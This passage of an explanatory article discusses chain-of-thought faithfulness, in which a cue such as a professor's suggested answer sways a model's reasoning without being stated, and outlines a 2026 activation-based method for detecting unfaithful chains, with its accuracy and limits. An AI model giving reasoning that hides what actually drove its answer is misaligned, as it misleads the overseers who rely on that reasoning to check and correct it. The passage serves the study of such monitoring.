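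The two views are compatible, because a text can contain the information an answer needs without including why the model wrote that information rather than something else. A fixed procedure leaves little room for an unstated reason to change the answer unnoticed. Suppose a prompt asks for 29+57 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 76. To reach 76 through long addition, the model has to write a wrong digit or carry, or give an answer that doesn't match its last line. A program can find any of these errors without knowing about the professor. A common-sense question may have plausible arguments for several answers, so a cue can affect which argument the model writes without producing an obvious mistake.

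### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Where no program can check the steps, researchers have tried to detect unfaithful reasoning from a model's activations. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, start from pairs of chains that answer the same question, one labeled faithful and the other unfaithful. Their method then works as follows:

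1. It averages the differences between the activations of the faithful and unfaithful chains, separately for each layer and each stage of the reasoning.
2. It translates these differences into words that the activations make the model more likely to write.
3. For a new chain, it measures how closely the activations match those words at each layer and stage, and how the match changes.
4. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

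In the faithful chains, the activations stayed linked to words about the question's content, and words about checking became more prominent toward the end. In the unfaithful chains, the link to the question's content faded early, and words about explaining and reporting dominated.

Wang and colleagues scored the method by averaging its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing would score 50%. Across five sets of questions, the method reached 74.9% with a Qwen3 model and 73.7% with a Llama 3.1 model, while the best alternative methods reached 65.5% and 64.4%. A language model that judged only the text of the Qwen3 chains averaged 57.5%.

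A detector with this accuracy still mislabels about a quarter of the chains. It also needs access to the model's activations, which the developers of most commercial models don't provide, and the quality of its training labels limits its accuracy.
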